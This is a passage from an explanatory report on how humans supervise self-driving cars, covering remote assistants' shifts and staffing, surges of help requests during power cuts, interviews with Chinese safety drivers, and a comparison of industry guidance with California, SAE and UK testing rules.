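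Remote assistants' working hours differ more between companies than their licences do. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks. May Mobility, which runs driverless vehicles in partnership with transit agencies and ride-hailing companies, schedules shifts of 7 hours 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Most vigilance research concerns people who watch continuously, so it applies only loosely to assistants who wait for requests. Error rates by hour of the shift would show whether Aurora's long shifts are a problem, but nobody has published them.

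All seven companies refused to say how often their cars need help. Waymo said its requests per mile had fallen materially but gave no number. Motional reported that the share of its remote interactions involving unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6%. This suggests that its software handles such obstacles better, but the share would also fall if other kinds of requests increased.

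The number of assistants doesn't show how often they answer either. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 assistants working without pause could give 8,400 answers an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles the fleet drove, but the real rate could be anywhere below that.

Markey also asked for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional said it had none. Five weeks after the school-bus event, Waymo declined to answer, citing confidentiality. Tesla did not answer the question, although two of its cars had by then crashed under remote control. The narratives of those crashes became public in May, after Markey had urged NHTSA to investigate remote assistance across the industry.

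One wrong answer and five crashes are too few to judge either remote assistance or remote driving. The federal crash-reporting order did not cover the school-bus event because there was no collision. Investigators could reconstruct it partly because there was video, and similar mistakes on streets without cameras may have gone unnoticed. If Waymo's assistants gave one answer every 100 miles and were right 99.9% of the time (both figures are invented), they would still give about 40 wrong answers a week. To show the real error rate, companies would have to publish the number of answers, the share that were wrong, and how often the software rejected a wrong one. For remote driving, Tesla would have to publish the number of takeovers and the distance driven.

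### When many cars ask at once

One assistant can serve dozens of cars because they normally need help at different times. But a power cut, such as the one in San Francisco when Waymo's cars shut down, can leave many cars needing help at once. If cars have to wait for a person at each failed traffic light, even a well-staffed centre can fall behind.

Suppose that 1,000 cars ask for help at every dark intersection, drive for two minutes between intersections and need 30 seconds of an assistant's time per request. If all 70 of Waymo's assistants did nothing else, they could answer 140 requests a minute, so each car would get an answer about every seven minutes. It would drive for two of those minutes and be stopped at an intersection for about five. With 2,000 cars and the same staff, each stop would last about 12 minutes. These numbers are invented, except for the 70 assistants, and the stops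 would be shorter if the software crossed some intersections without asking.

Waymo says it can shift work between its centres and bring in more assistants when needed. Zoox's letter describes reducing the number of robotaxis in service when its remote staff are stretched. Running fewer cars limits new requests for help, but cars already on the road still need answers or a safe place to stop. Some also need a person at the scene, as the Waymo cars stuck by a San Francisco freeway ramp in 2024 did.

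The problem could get worse as cars ask for less help on ordinary days. Waymo expects its software to keep needing less help per mile and plans to adjust its staffing accordingly. A company that staffs for the average day will have fewer assistants per car during a power cut. Keeping extra assistants in reserve would help, as would software that can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop without asking an assistant.

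## Interviews and operating rules: what the job of a safety driver involves

Fleet records include the number of takeovers but rarely the reasons a safety driver took over or decided to wait, which drivers can explain themselves. For *Work with AI and Work for AI*, Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 safety drivers from eight companies in China between March and July 2022. The early-takeover strategies that Mukherjee and colleagues cite appear to come from these interviews.

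Two of the researchers first watched safety drivers at work. They then recruited participants through professional groups, social media and personal contacts, and interviewed each for about an hour by voice call. The drivers had an average of 6.8 years' professional driving experience, often in taxis or ride-hailing, and nine no longer worked as safety drivers. They had supervised Level 3 or Level 4 cars on city streets. Neither could handle every situation, so the driver had to judge when to step in.

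### Learning where the car is weak

Training lasted from a few weeks to a few months and moved from closed courses to busy streets. One driver said about half of the group failed the exams. Most companies taught drivers how to operate the car but taught them little about how its software works.

The drivers said they learned the car's weaknesses mainly from its mistakes on the road. One had heard in training that the radar often misses low objects, but found this hard to act on when an obstacle suddenly appeared. The driver remembered the lesson after being startled by one. Another driver needed about a year to get to know the car.

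One safety driver had reported a fault at the same intersection several times without getting it fixed. Others said their cars stopped so readily that they had to keep checking for traffic behind, and that novices who didn't were prone to crashes. Some other motorists also deliberately stopped in front of the test cars to see what would happen.

Software updates made some of this knowledge obsolete. Engineers described each new version only roughly and could not say when it might fail. One engineer said a car was fixed, but it then nearly hit an obstacle during the test drive. *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), voluntary guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, recommends briefing drivers at least daily on updates and known limitations. These briefings should help with problems the engineers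 know about, but not with faults nobody has noticed yet.

### When to take over

Companies differed on how soon their drivers should take over. One driver's company wanted fewer quick takeovers, because once a person intervenes, engineers cannot see what the car would have done. Another driver's manager insisted that drivers take over at the first sign of trouble.

Waiting to collect better data leaves a driver less time to stop the car. In the earlier example of a car at 30 mph, a driver with a one-second reaction time needs about two seconds of warning to stop. If the driver waits one more second to see how the car responds, they need about three. They can then no longer brake in time for errors that become visible between two and three seconds before impact. A company can reduce this risk by asking drivers to wait only when the road is clear, or by letting them take over early and simulating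 what the car would have done, as Waymo did.

The drivers said that in emergencies they ignored company guidance and acted on instinct. Twenty-one of the 26 preferred to take control in a risky situation even if the car's decision might be right. One would overrule the car even after its decisions had repeatedly proved better than the driver's own. Drivers on the Gothenburg test track had the opposite problem and waited for the car to brake. The interviewed drivers may not behave the way they say they do. One admitted to occasionally letting the car behave strangely on an empty road, out of curiosity.

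### Who takes the blame

Chinese traffic law held the safety driver responsible for the test car, so the driver could lose licence points for a violation caused by the software. A company could pay compensation but could not restore the points, which matter to someone who drives for a living. Eight drivers said their companies punished or dismissed people over accidents, and two thirds of the interviewees thought their company assigned responsibility unfairly.

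One driver described being at fault either way, because a driver who takes over just before a crash may share the blame for it and one who doesn't has failed to do the job. Some companies accepted full responsibility for a collision if nobody had interfered with the automation, which gave a driver who expected a crash a reason to leave the controls alone. The drivers said they would intervene anyway, though one was unsure whether colleagues would. A company could remove this incentive by promising not to punish any takeover made in good faith, even one that comes too late.

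### What drivers say about their attention

The drivers' accounts seem to conflict with the research on vigilance. Of the 26 drivers, 24 said that supervising the car took much more attention than driving it. Few mentioned any loss of attention over time, and some said their focus improved.

Chu and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that the drivers took regular breaks and usually drove for no more than an hour at a time, that the streets were busy, and that a mistake could injure them. Short stints can't be the whole explanation, because most of the decline in attention in laboratory tasks comes in the first half hour. Busy streets and a car that often makes mistakes are more convincing reasons, but both would apply less to a mature system on a quiet road. Chu and colleagues also acknowledge that drivers may have been reluctant to admit lapses.

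Interviews can reveal drivers' strategies, the pressures they face and the settings they find difficult, but not what share of errors they catch. Even an honest driver cannot report an error they never noticed, and participants in the vigilance experiments missed signals even when they felt they were making an effort.

Passengers report some lapses. In late 2025 a passenger in San Francisco posted a video of a Tesla safety driver slumped forward until the car's alert woke him. The passenger claimed that the driver fell asleep repeatedly and that Tesla had not answered a complaint for more than a week, according to The Daily Dot's *Rider says Tesla robotaxi says “safety driver” fell asleep repeatedly*. If the account is accurate, the alert did not stop the driver from falling asleep again, but one video is not enough to tell how common such lapses are.

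A company might miss such lapses if its supervisors have too many safety operators to oversee. CleanTechnica's *Fired Tesla Robotaxi Supervisor Files Suit In Houston* (2026) describes a lawsuit filed in July 2026 by a former Tesla robotaxi supervisor named Medrano, who alleges that Tesla fired him for raising safety concerns. He says he was meant to oversee 15 safety operators but ended up with 38, who covered three eight-hour shifts a day. His duties included auditing videos of their driving, riding along with them and handling incidents.

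These claims come from one side, a person seeking reinstatement and compensation. But the ratio matters because a larger team produces more driving to review. If each operator worked five shifts a week, 38 operators would produce about 1,520 hours of driving a week. Watching 2% of it would take about 30 hours, compared with 12 hours for a team of 15.

### What the rules require

California approved new rules for automated vehicles in April 2026. Some provisions took effect immediately and others in phases, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. The table compares the industry guidance with the sections on in-car test drivers in the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, as they apply to ordinary cars.

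| Safeguard | Problem it targets | Industry guidance | California's test-driver sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Unsafe driving, too much trust in the car | Three years' driving experience, no recent serious violations, drug test, interviews about attitude | Licence held for three years, at most one violation point, no at-fault injury crash, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years |
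| Training | Slow or wrong responses | Classroom, closed course with staged failures, supervised driving, refreshers | Instruction on the system's limits, defensive driving |
| Shift limits | Tiredness, declining vigilance | Written limit on hours, and 15 minutes' rest every two hours as a baseline | No limit |
| Second person | Distraction, too many tasks | At least two people in early testing | Not required |
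| Gaze monitoring | Looking away, falling asleep | Live alerts, or regular review of the data | Not required |
| Fatigue checks | Starting a shift unfit | Check before driving that the crew is rested | Not required |

California limits hours for test drivers of heavy goods vehicles and requires companies to assess the risk of fatigue among remote drivers. The fatigue requirement covers a remote driver who moves a stuck robotaxi at 10 mph, but the sections on in-car test drivers contain no equivalent for someone supervising a car at 65 mph.

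A California test driver must know the technology's limitations. The Chinese interviews suggest that nobody can fully do this just after an update, when even the engineers may not know what has changed. The test driver must also sit in the driver's seat. Tesla's early arrangement in Austin would not have met this requirement because, according to Electrek (2025), the monitor sat on the passenger side with a finger on a kill switch.

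Electrek compares the job of Tesla's safety drivers in the Bay Area to supervising Level 2 driver assistance. California's test-driver requirements cover only Level 3 to 5 systems and their prototypes, so they may not apply to Tesla's drivers, even though these drivers are paid to do much the same work as test drivers.

The engineering standard for test drivers is SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020), usually called J3018. It covers people who supervise Level 3 to 5 prototypes from inside the vehicle, but not remote driving. The 2020 revision added the consortium's guidance and changed J3018 from an information report to a recommended practice, which is still weaker than a legal requirement.

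Companies testing automated vehicles in the UK must have a safety driver who is "ready, able and willing" to resume control, according to *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026). The same document sets out a separate process for pilots without a safety driver. The code of practice for trials, *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019), has allowed safety drivers to work from outside the vehicle. The government updated the code in June 2026 to simplify and clarify the requirements for safety drivers.

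### How well the safeguards are supported

Much of the evidence for these safeguards comes from volunteers, car owners and people in other monitoring jobs, so it can show whether a safeguard is likely to help, but not how much more often a professional safety driver would catch failures with it.

Companies can screen out applicants with poor driving records, but screening is less useful against complacency, which develops after hiring. Uber's operator in Tempe had earned a performance award a few months before the fatal crash. The consortium sensibly wants recruits who expect the car to fail, but a hiring interview can't show how much someone will trust the car after a year. Some Chinese companies preferred younger recruits for their reflexes. Chu and colleagues cite several studies that found no significant difference in how well young and middle-aged people take over from the car, so age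 limits seem hard to justify.

The interviews and the Gothenburg crashes both suggest that classroom instruction is not enough to train safety drivers. Both support the consortium's advice to stage failures on a closed course, and never on public roads. The consortium also recommends refresher training, but the Chinese drivers said their companies provided little of it once they were no longer novices.

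The consortium acknowledged in 2019 that no definitive research existed on shift limits for test drivers, and pointed to limits for pilots, lorry drivers and train crews. Those limits mainly address tiredness over a whole day, but vigilance can decline within minutes. If performance falls during the first half hour and then levels off, a driver spends three quarters of a two-hour stint at the lower level, compared with half of a one-hour stint. The one-hour stints in China therefore fit the vigilance research better than the consortium's two-hour baseline.

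A second person can take notes, watch the equipment and notice if the driver picks up a phone. An engineer on board can also explain the car's behaviour, which is how many of the Chinese drivers learned about it. Uber removed its second operator before the Tempe crash. That is a strong argument for keeping one, but we can't tell from a single case how many crashes a second person prevents. The consortium recommends two people mainly for early testing. It also warns that staying vigilant gets harder as failures become rarer, which is a reason to keep the second person later on, when companies have the most to gain from removing them.

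Researchers have tested gaze alerts more directly. The Gothenburg crashes showed that drivers can watch the road and still not respond. The consortium accepts periodic review of recordings instead of live alerts. Such a review is a weaker safeguard because it can correct a habit only after the event, and only if someone has time to watch the recordings.

Fatigue checks before a shift can identify a driver who has slept badly or taken medicine that causes drowsiness, but they cannot detect the mental tiredness that builds up during the shift, which several of the Chinese drivers described. A company could test whether shorter stints or a second person would help by assigning them to randomly chosen shifts, then searching the recordings for dangerous errors that the driver missed.
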